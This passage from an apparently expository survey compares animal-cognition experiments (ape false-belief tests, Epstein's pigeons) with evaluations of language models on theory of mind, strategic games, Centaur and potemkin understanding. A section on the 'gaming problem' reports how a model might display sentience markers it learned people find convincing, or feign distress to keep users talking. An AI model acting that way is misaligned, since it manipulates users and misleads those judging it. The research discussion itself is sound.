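Apes could still pass by using a more elaborate rule. They could learn that the barrier blocks a line of sight, as a wall does, and expect people to search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object. Kano and colleagues accept this possibility, although they cite an experiment with chimpanzees and mirrors as evidence against it. An ape that uses its own experience to work out what someone else can see has arguably gone beyond reading behaviour. But it could understand that the man did not see the object being moved without understanding that he has a false belief, and then use Perner and Ruffman's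 rule to predict where he will search. The barrier experiment is therefore better evidence that apes attribute perception than that they attribute belief.

Other experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Chimpanzees did not preferentially beg from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through. But when competing for food, they tried to steal from behind a screen they knew to be opaque and not from behind one they had seen through. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), the apes had to act, not just look, so their success is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of eye movements. This does not by itself rule out that they were following behavioural rules.

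### A signature limit

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed an ability between following a behaviour rule and fully understanding belief. On their account, people have a fast, minimal system from infancy that records where an agent last encountered an object. Adults also have a slower, more flexible system that represents beliefs as such. The minimal system is enough to pass every ape experiment described here.

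This proposal predicts a specific limit, because a record of an object's location cannot represent a mistake about what the object is. Suppose a toy is blue on one side and red on the other. A man who wants a blue toy sees this one enter the left box with its blue side showing, and later sees it cross to the right box with its red side showing. He should think there are two toys and search the left box for the blue one. A system that records where he last encountered the object would predict that he will search the right box. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes for this limit, and such a test would be more informative than another experiment in which an object changes places.

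### Trouble replicating the infant results

The ape experiments depend on a looking test that has not always worked with people. By 2019, several teams had tried to repeat the infant studies. They generally succeeded when the object moved while the actor was watching and failed when it moved while the actor was away. In some of the failed attempts, people looked at the wrong box more often than chance would predict.

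The strategies in the table suggest why. People who just look where the object last was will seem to understand false beliefs in one version and get the other wrong. Kano and colleagues used the version that had been hard to replicate, and their opaque group again favoured the correct box. The result held without three apes that had seen the same version in 2016, although only 11 remained. The bias was 0.52, compared with 0.65 in the earlier study. The apes therefore did not show the positional habit that may explain the human results. But most of these experiments were run by overlapping teams and used some of the same animals, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence than another by the same one.

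### Early scores of language models

A language model can take a false-belief test as a written story. In research first circulated in 2023, Michal Kosinski compared 11 models with children on two kinds of story. In one kind, an object moves while a character is away, as in Sally's case. In the other, a character finds a closed bag with a misleading label, such as popcorn labelled "chocolate". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests do not measure it in people.

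Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and should not believe the label. GPT-3.5 solved many of the original stories but still attributed the false belief to characters in the altered ones. The change resembles Kano's barrier because it affects only what the character can see. If a model has learned that characters in such stories believe the label, it will pass the original version and fail the altered one.

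James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to models and people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 did better than people on this test. In further experiments, GPT-4 did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, instead of asking it to say definitely whether the speaker had known. It had failed the original test because it was too cautious about committing to an answer. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker had not known even when the story no longer implied it, so its high score probably reflected a bias towards attributing ignorance.

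### A missing capacity or a misread scene

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from using "theory of mind" in two senses. Some researchers mean giving the answers that people give, while others mean reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. A calculator and a table of stored products can both give the right product, but only the calculator computes it. Most positive claims about language models rely on matching answers, and most negative ones use altered stories to argue that the computation is different, so both can be right.

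Hu and colleagues warn that adversarial examples, such as altered false-belief stories, can shift a test from theory of mind towards general reasoning. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a model has to notice the word "transparent", infer that the character can see the popcorn, and infer what she believes. It could fail at any of these steps, and only the last concerns belief. If a model understands the scene in 70% of stories, infers the right belief in all of those, and goes by the label in the rest, it will score 70% even though its reasoning about beliefs is sound.

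When a model fails a false-belief test in which the bag is transparent, researchers can look for the source of the error by asking in a separate run whether the character can see what is in the bag. If the model answers yes but still predicts that she will believe the label, it has failed to connect seeing with believing. If it answers no, it has misread the scene. The runs should be separate because the question about seeing would draw attention to the transparency. Researchers should also test people on the altered stories, because a hurried reader may miss one word too.

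A model that often fails to work out what a character can see will be unreliable at predicting people, even if its reasoning about beliefs is sound. This defence of the models also becomes as hard to test as Penn and Povinelli's collection of rules if its proponents explain away each failure with a new claim about the scene.

Hu and colleagues also note that developers can train later versions of closed models on published test items. A model may then pass without any change in how it handles other stories, much as a reasoning model recognised renamed Blocksworld problems. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which examined 41 open models, adds that many studies draw general conclusions from a few closed ones. It reports that earlier research usually found some sensitivity to characters' beliefs, but that this sensitivity falls short of human performance and breaks down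 after minor changes.

### Reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested whether models that reason before answering still have this weakness. They wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's alterations, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. They also scored the models' explanations and compared Claude with its reasoning on and off. Reasoning models were consistently more robust to altered stories and changes of wording.

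de Haan and colleagues think that these models have become better at finding the correct solution and have not acquired a new form of theory of mind. They draw on research which found that training in reasoning mainly helps models produce answers that the original model could already reach in some of its attempts. This argument is harder to apply to false-belief stories than to mathematics. A correct solution to a hard mathematical problem is rarely luck, but a model that guesses between two containers will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. An occasional correct answer from the original model is therefore little evidence that it already had the ability.

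The paper also treats acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. By that standard, robustness is a large part of what the earlier models lacked, and gaining it is more than a technical improvement. Someone interested in how a model reaches its answers can reasonably ask for more than robust performance, because a model could answer correctly by writing out who saw what and applying the rule that people search where they last saw things. The same rule complicates the interpretation of the ape experiments.

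### Playing against an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with games in which a player has to use its expectations about an opponent. Mentalization here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. In the inspection game, an employee repeatedly chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to their choices.

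Sohail and colleagues compared three accounts of how each group played. A reward learner repeats choices that have earned rewards, without representing the opponent. A first-order player predicts the opponent's next choice from its past choices. A second-order player also considers how its own choices will change what the opponent expects. Some language models received an extra prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

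| Player | Rounds in which it changed its choice | Average payoff (scale 0 to 1) | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 0.545 | Second-order |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.533 | Second-order |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 0.371 | Reward learner |
| GPT-4.1 with prediction prompt | 70% | 0.556 | Second-order |
| DeepSeek | 0.4% | 0.359 | Reward learner |
| DeepSeek with prediction prompt | 39% | 0.502 | First-order |
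| Gemini 2.0 Flash with prediction prompt | 22% | 0.448 | Second-order |

The paper interprets the effect of the prompt as a shift towards more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent, but the accuracy of the predictions suggests a simpler explanation for two of the three models. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more with the prompt than without it. Without it, DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which an adaptive employer can easily exploit. Making predictions, even bad ones, may have helped these two models by making their own choices less predictable.

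The account that fits best can still fit poorly. The reward learner fitted to DeepSeek would work in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. For GPT-5, the second-order account reproduced the payoff and how often the model worked, but underestimated how often it changed its choice. This partial match is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 responded to its opponent in a sophisticated way, but not that it used the computation in the account.

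In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, players faced opponents at three levels of sophistication. The language models chose between the letters J, Q and Z because they have known biases when choosing between rock, paper and scissors. GPT-5 earned more than people against every opponent, and was the only player to do better as the opponents became more sophisticated. According to a model fitted to its choices, it usually reasoned one level above its opponent, which is the best response. People did this clearly only against the simplest opponent. But players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher, so the inferred levels explain little about who won.

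These opponents were algorithms with fixed ways of responding, so a player could also beat them by finding patterns in their moves. To distinguish this from reasoning about beliefs, researchers could tell the player that its opponent has seen a false record of the player's earlier moves. A player that considers what the opponent believes should adjust from the first round, while one that only looks for patterns should adjust after seeing a pattern in the opponent's moves.

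Another reason for GPT-5's advantage over people is that the models could see a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds.

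## Trained imitations in pigeons and language models

Le Pelley and Lind used computer simulations to show that simple learning could produce behaviour that looks like metacognition or planning. Around 1980, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleague Robert Epstein tried something similar with live pigeons. They taught the birds simple skills, then tested whether the birds would combine them into behaviour that researchers had taken as signs of insight, self-recognition and symbolic communication in chimpanzees. In the self-recognition study, pigeons used a mirror to find and peck a blue dot on their own bodies. According to *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (Scarf and Colombo, 2020), Skinner and Epstein first called this work the Pigeon Simulation Project, but changed "Pigeon" to "Columban", from the scientific name for pigeons, because it sounded more like computing.

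### The box and the banana

The insight study copied an experiment that Wolfgang Köhler reported in 1917. Köhler hung a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees and left a wooden crate some distance away. All six jumped for the banana and failed. One then paced about for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate towards the banana, climbed on top and tore the banana down. Köhler thought the chimpanzee had seen the solution rather than found it by trial and error.

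Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things, so Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, could control how their birds learned to do both. The training had three parts:

1. The bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which appeared at different places along the wall. Pushing earned nothing when the spot was absent, and the bird stopped doing it at those times.
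2. With the box fixed in place, the bird learned to climb onto it and peck a toy banana hanging overhead.
3. The bird spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it no longer jumped or flew at it.

In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then they rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it solved the problem within four minutes of the experimenters dimming the bright filming lights.

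Seven other pigeons had different training.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to a target and climbing, with jumping and flying discouraged | 4 | All solved the problem |
| The same, but with jumping and flying not discouraged | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Pecking the banana, but no climbing | 2 | Neither solved it |
| Climbing, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
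| Climbing, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |

All five birds that had learned both to climb and to push towards a target succeeded, compared with one of the other six. If the training had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues explain the performance with familiar learning principles. The birds looked confused because the banana and the box prompted competing actions. They soon stopped trying to reach the banana, as they had in training, so they turned to the box and pushed it. Once the box was under the banana, the birds faced the scene in which they had learned to climb and peck. This does not explain why they pushed the box towards the banana, which had never been a target for pushing, and Epstein and colleagues admit that the reason is unclear.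 They did find that birds with no training in pecking the banana did not push the box towards it until they had this training.

In a later experiment, Epstein put the box behind a door (*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, 1987). A pigeon that had separately learned to open doors, push boxes, climb and peck the banana quickly combined all four skills.

### Gallup's reply

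Gordon Gallup, whose 1970 study of chimpanzees was the model for the self-recognition experiment, objected to the experiment in 1985. Scarf and Colombo report his argument that rewarding one species for closer and closer approximations to another's behaviour can reproduce that behaviour, but does not show that it arose in the same way in the other species. The psychologist Euan Macphail, by contrast, saw every reason to suppose that the pigeons had solved the banana problem exactly as the chimpanzee had.

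The pigeons show that learned skills can combine into a sudden and direct solution, but Gallup is right that Köhler's chimpanzee may have found its solution some other way. Nobody knows much about its earlier experience with boxes. Epstein and colleagues say that chimpanzees and children have probably had the relevant experiences before they succeed. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Gallup's description fits the insight study less well, because Epstein and colleagues never rewarded the birds for pushing the box towards the banana and so did not train the final routine step by step. Their result also weakens the case for insight in the chimpanzee. Köhler's evidence for insight was that the chimpanzee's solution came suddenly, after a pause, and ran smoothly to the end. Pigeons with the right skills did the same, so these features are about equally likely whether an animal has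 insight or combines learned skills, and Gallup's argument does not change this.

Epstein did not claim that the pigeons had insight in Köhler's sense. He and his colleagues thought that such concepts get in the way of finding out what controls behaviour. But the pigeons' success does not rule out that they understood the box would help them reach the banana, and it took a different experiment to test this.

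### A box that was no use

*"Insight" in pigeons* (Cook and Fowler, 2013) first repeated the original result with two birds. One solved the problem on its first test, in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box around for 20 minutes without success, because its training had rewarded pushing without teaching it to stop at the target. After Cook and Fowler corrected the training, this bird solved the problem in 128 seconds.

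They then gave two pigeons a choice of boxes. Both boxes were blue and the same size, but one had a funnel and metal knobs on top, so a bird could not stand on it. In training, the birds had earned food equally for pushing either box to the target, and they had stood only on other boxes. A pigeon that understood what the box was for should move only the flat one, while a pigeon that chained together learned actions should push both.

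Both birds pushed both boxes. One bird moved the flat box 443 cm and the useless box 375 cm over two tests, and never reached the banana. The other reached it in all three tests, but in one of them it had moved the useless box much further than the flat one. With a single box, 86% to 100% of each bird's pushes had moved the box closer to the banana, compared with 48% to 75% with two boxes.

This result favours the explanation that the pigeons chained learned actions. Cook and Fowler also checked that one of the birds could tell the boxes apart. But the birds had never stood on either blue box, so they had to judge by eye which one would hold them. A pigeon might understand that it needs something to stand on and still be bad at this judgement. In keeping with Gallup's objection, the result also concerns only pigeons. To find out whether chimpanzees chain learned actions too, researchers would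 have to give them a similar choice.

### Pigeons that misread words

Scarf and Colombo think the original project relied too much on tests of success, so they compared the patterns of errors that pigeons and primates make, including in a spelling task. In earlier work, six baboons had learned to tell four-letter English words from thousands of meaningless strings. Scarf, Colombo and others trained four pigeons in the same way. Each bird learned between 26 and 58 words. The pigeons classified new words correctly 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the baboons.

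Like human readers, the baboons and pigeons also tended to mistake a string for a real word when it was a word with two middle letters swapped, such as DNOE for DONE. Scarf and Colombo conclude that pigeons and primates do not differ qualitatively on this task. The shared error is only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that judges strings by their resemblance to known words might accept DNOE. But the pigeons had never seen a person make this mistake, so it must have come from the way they processed the letters, whereas a language model could have learned it from examples in human text.

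### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to imitate people in psychological experiments. They wrote out the records of 160 experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

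Centaur's fit was measured by the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A lower score means a better fit. The formula e^(−score) converts the score back into a typical probability, so Centaur's score of 0.44 for new participants corresponds to 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way and compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with specialised models from cognitive science.

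| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the fine-tuning data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also succeeded with a new story and a new kind of problem, so it had not just memorised what people do in particular experiments.

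In these tests, the model sees what the person has done so far, so it can do fairly well by continuing the pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play on its own, so that it saw its own earlier choices instead of a person's. One task was the two-step task, which helps show how a player makes choices. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. If a ship goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while one who considers where the ships usually go will take the other ship, because it is more likely to go to that planet. Some people mainly use the first strategy, some mainly use the second, and some mix the two.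 Centaur's simulated players showed a similar spread.

Binz and colleagues conclude that one can discover models that capture human behaviour across many domains. They describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, so they do not claim that it already is one. In one example, they used Centaur to find choices that a simple, interpretable model had failed to predict, then improved the simple model until it fitted as well as Centaur. This is a good use for an imitation, and it does not require Centaur to think as people do.

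Some of their other results suggest a closer resemblance. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it, and its activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did.

### The LAPITHS study

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that such results show only that Centaur behaves like people. They call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like performance the ascription fallacy. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so we would expect a close match whatever goes on inside it. The response times add little evidence, because people take longer over choices where they are divided, and a model that predicts their choices well will also predict which choices those are.

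Da Pelo and colleagues gave the two-step task to five language models, without fine-tuning them on human choices, to show that other systems could do as well as Centaur. A program looked up information about the task in a file and added it to the prompt. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54, or 58% in the terms used above, and the worst scored about 0.58, or 56%. They compared these scores with Centaur's 0.51, or 60%, on the version with a new story.

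This comparison is weaker than it looks. The models' file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which people have to learn from experience. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, the scores of those models rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. The researchers also estimated each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's probabilities came directly from the network. By their own approximate test, four of the five models still did significantly worse than Centaur. The fifth did not (p ≈ 0.095), but that doesn't show it is as good as Centaur.

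So the experiment does not show that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce under fair conditions, but it does support, perhaps by accident, the more general point that a model can match people's choices without using the same mechanism. A model that looks up where the treasure is can agree with people's choices nearly as well as Centaur does, and people did not choose that way.

Da Pelo and colleagues also asked three of the models to write out predictions of activity in 14 brain regions. The predictions correlated with real recordings at 0.86 to 0.93, but the prompt included an example activity pattern. The models may have largely copied it, which is a reason to distrust high correlations of this kind. This problem has little bearing on Centaur, because Binz and colleagues predicted brain activity from the model's internal activations.

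Finally, Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur's design with what theories of human learning require. They gave it full marks for reproducing the human error pattern, but only 0.17 out of 1 for its mechanism. They marked it down because its weights do not change during the task, it has no explicit calculation of where each spaceship leads, and its memory lacks human limits. The difference in memory is real, but the other two criticisms assume that a network's mechanism can be inferred from its design. The Sokoban network had no built-in planning procedure either, but researchers found a plan when they looked inside it. Centaur could have learned to track rewards and routes in its activations, and nobody can rule this out without examining them.

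### Why copied errors are weak evidence

Text written by people contains many examples of them misjudging probabilities and falling for trick questions, as well as long descriptions of these errors by psychologists. A language model can therefore learn to reproduce an error without the process that causes it in people. It can also learn to express uncertainty by copying people who were unsure, without being unsure itself.

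This undermines the usual reason for studying errors, which is that a simpler mechanism would be unlikely to make the same ones. In the invented example with a likelihood ratio of 12, the rival mechanism produced the error pattern only 5% of the time. If the rival has learned from text in which people make the error, that figure might rise to 50%. The ratio would then be 1.2, and a researcher who started with even odds would be 55% confident in the capacity instead of 92%. Agents in *CogArena* reproduced human biases much more often than human abilities, which fits this explanation well.

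A language model trained to predict what people write might make a human-like error because it processes the problem as people do, and learning that process could even help it predict their words. But it might also have learned to predict the same words with less computation, so the error doesn't help to distinguish the two explanations.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a similar difficulty with sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Scientists look for sentience in animals through markers, observable properties that suggest it. In an essay excerpted by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, Birch and Andrews point out that a language model may display such markers because it has learned what people find convincing. They call this the gaming problem. The case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced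 in 2022 that a language model was sentient, prompted the essay.

This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. Another excerpt, on the LSE website (2023), explains that seeming sentient could help a system without feelings achieve many of the objectives it might have. For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might do better if it seems to mind when they leave. In the Undark interview *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch said that AI could already convince large numbers of people quite easily that it was sentient.

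In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts this with research on animals. If a mouse behaves as though it is in pain, researchers don't have to worry that it has learned what humans find persuasive. This is true of an untrained mouse, but people can train animals too. Skinner and Epstein's pigeons pecked at a dot on their bodies after training, and Hans tapped out answers. The pigeon experimenters knew what each bird had learned, which protected their experiments from misinterpretation. The developer of a language model may not know in detail what its training text contains, and outside researchers often have no access to it. Da Pelo and colleagues note that Meta has not disclosed exactly what Llama 3.1 was trained on.

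### Possible remedies

An obvious remedy is to remove the relevant text before training, which would make the model comparable to the pigeons that never learned to climb. If an error pattern disappears in a model trained without that text, the original model had probably copied it. If the pattern remains, it more likely comes from how the model processes the problem.

Binz and colleagues did this in a limited way when they left all studies of logical reasoning out of Centaur's fine-tuning data and tested the model on it. But Llama's earlier training data already included a great deal of human reasoning, good and bad, so leaving out those studies removed only a small part of it. The Sokoban network is a more complete example. It learned only from reward, so its tendency to do better with extra time could not have come from copying people.

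Filtering a language model's training text this thoroughly would be much harder. Deleting every discussion of pain would still leave stories in which people flinch, and if those were deleted too, the model might not understand the questions. A negative result would be ambiguous, because the model might have the capacity but lack the words for it.

Researchers can also look for signatures that the training text could not have contained. Lindsey tried this by injecting concepts into Claude. Claude could not have learned from any document which concept he would inject, although it could still have learned from text how people talk about intrusive thoughts. Birch has suggested looking for "deep computational markers" below the surface of behaviour, but he does not claim to know what they are.

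Scientific American reports that Birch and others have also tried to avoid relying on self-reports by adapting an experiment with hermit crabs. In the original, researchers gave the crabs electric shocks of different strengths and recorded which shocks made them leave their shells. A test of this kind measures what a model chooses rather than what it says about its feelings, which is an improvement because a model can easily repeat what people say about pain. But people also write about what they would give up to avoid pain, so a model could learn to imitate those choices too.

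The remedy researchers have tried most often is to use new tasks, such as the altered false-belief stories, the renamed Blocksworld problems and the new story in Centaur's two-step task. These tasks are good at exposing memorised answers, but less useful against a model that has learned a general tendency. For example, a model that has learned how people react to losses can apply this to a gamble nobody has seen before.

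A new task is more informative if imitation and the human process predict different results, as with the pigeons' two boxes. Da Pelo and colleagues mention research in which people who had to remember something else during the two-step task relied less on where the spaceships usually go. Researchers could give Centaur the same extra memory task. If it shares the human limit, it should shift towards repeating whichever choice was last rewarded. If it has only learned to imitate ordinary sessions, it should choose as it did before, or perhaps more randomly because the prompt is unfamiliar. Researchers would first have to check that none of the 160 experiments in its training data included an extra memory task, since Centaur could otherwise have learned the shift from the participants.

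## Conceptual understanding in language models

If a person can define a haiku, we usually assume that they understand the concept. This assumption is riskier for a language model, because its training text contains many definitions of haiku and it could reproduce one. A model that understands the concept should also be able to recognise a haiku it has never seen, write one on a given subject and repair one with a missing line.

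*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes human concepts as causal mental models, roughly what researchers looked for in rooks and crows. It argues that a language model could get near-perfect test scores from complex statistical correlations, without humanlike understanding. Two later papers, with some authors in common, propose ways to distinguish such correlations from understanding. One tests whether models can apply concepts they have defined, and the other tests which assumptions guide how a network learns a new task.

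### Why short exams work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept, when one could ask endless questions about it. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen poem is enough to expose the mistake.

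Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a set of questions, none of them superfluous, for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Only a person who understands the concept can answer every question in S correctly. In this invented example, suppose people interpret "haiku" in only the first three ways listed. Each of the four columns represents a poem and gives the number of syllables in each of its lines. The entries show whether someone with that row's interpretation would call the poem a haiku.

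| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 4-6-4 | 3-5-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no | no |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | no | yes | no | no |
| Any three short lines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any three lines with an odd total of syllables | yes | no | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 poems together form another. But a language model might have the odd interpretation in the last row, which no person has. It would judge the first three poems correctly and pass a test using either set, but wrongly accept the 3-5-3 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and call each case the model gets wrong a potemkin.

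An exam designed for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are ones that people have too. Adding the 3-5-3 poem to the exam would reveal this model's misunderstanding, but a model following another strange rule might still pass.

### Defining and applying

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They took a correct definition as the keystone, then gave the models three tasks:

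- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example fits the concept.
- **Generating:** writing an example that also meets other requirements, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or no longer fits it.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly. On the classification task, guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

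| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

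The paper's overall classification rate of 0.55 is double the error rate, scaled so that 1 means guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that this makes the failures look worse than they are. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the paper had not doubled. For generating examples in game theory, two models had a rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so they must have failed every time.

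Some of the tasks require much more than understanding the concept. In one, the model must construct a game with three options per player, no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt, and the models had only one attempt per concept. Writing haiku also requires counting syllables, which is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens. Hu and colleagues made a similar point about altered false-belief stories.

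The correct answers are also less certain for the psychological biases. The models had to say whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias, and answers counted as correct if they matched the majority opinion of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the psychologists in 41% of cases, but was wrong in only 9% of cases in game theory, where the definitions determine the answer. Some of its apparent errors about biases may be reasonable disagreements.

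### Do people do any better?

The LessWrong post also points out that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding the material. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so they cannot say how much smaller the gap would be in people. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they chose the examples for that purpose. The post's author guesses that people who can define a concept would fail less often than the models. This seems plausible, and one could check it by giving people the same definition test, then giving the same three tasks to those who pass.

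A further objection is that understanding comes in degrees. In the formal framework, a single wrong answer means that f differs from f\*, so an economist who misreads one table of payoffs would not count as understanding Pareto optimality. A model that classifies 72.5% of examples correctly surely has some grasp of the concepts, or at least of features that correlate with them.

Neither objection shows that defining a concept is a good test of understanding it. If people can also define concepts they cannot apply, a definition is weaker evidence of understanding in people than Mancoridis and colleagues assume, but that does not make it stronger evidence in models. The models they tested could define nearly all the concepts, including many they then misapplied.

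A longer exam might test understanding better. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated one by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found only modest gains. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got the next ten questions right. If its mistakes were independent, a model that answered 95% of questions correctly would meet this standard only about 60% of the time.

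### Models that reject their own examples

A person with a mistaken idea of a haiku should still apply it consistently. To test whether models do, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine of them for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked in a separate query whether each item fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The reasoning models contradicted themselves much less often, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1.5%.

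GPT-4o therefore does not seem to have a single interpretation of these concepts, so it is hard to describe its interpretation as unusual. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, always agreed with its own examples of biases, although it often disagreed with the psychologists. It may have a consistent idea of each bias but include different cases than they do, or it may handle clear examples well and borderline ones badly. Consistency is not evidence that an interpretation is correct, since a model that accepts any poem with an odd number of syllables as a haiku would also agree with its own 3-5-3 example.

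Reasoning models had no such advantage on a second automatic test. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. It was also told to write versions of its answers containing a subtle error, and it graded those too. The grades were wrong or inconsistent with the answers 31% of the time overall and 33% for o3-mini.

This result is a lower bound on mistakes of any kind, because a model may fail to notice some of its own. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound on potemkins, but a model could understand a concept and still overlook a subtle error, or try to insert an error and leave the answer correct. This may be why o3-mini did so much worse here than when judging its own examples.

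### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network's understanding without asking it for definitions. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler had learned anything like Newton's laws.

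A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, given at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed where they were.

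The team then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some of them when it extrapolates. These preferences are its inductive bias. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should prefer rules based on the Newtonian state of a solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe tests this by fine-tuning the network on many small tasks and comparing its answers for inputs it has not been trained on.

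When there is a limited number of states and the answers are yes or no, the test uses two quantities:

R = P(same answer | same state)

D = P(different answers | different states)

A network that always answered yes would have a perfect R but a D of zero. Planets can be in infinitely many states, so for orbits the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. After fine-tuning on 100 small tasks, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

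### The recovered force laws

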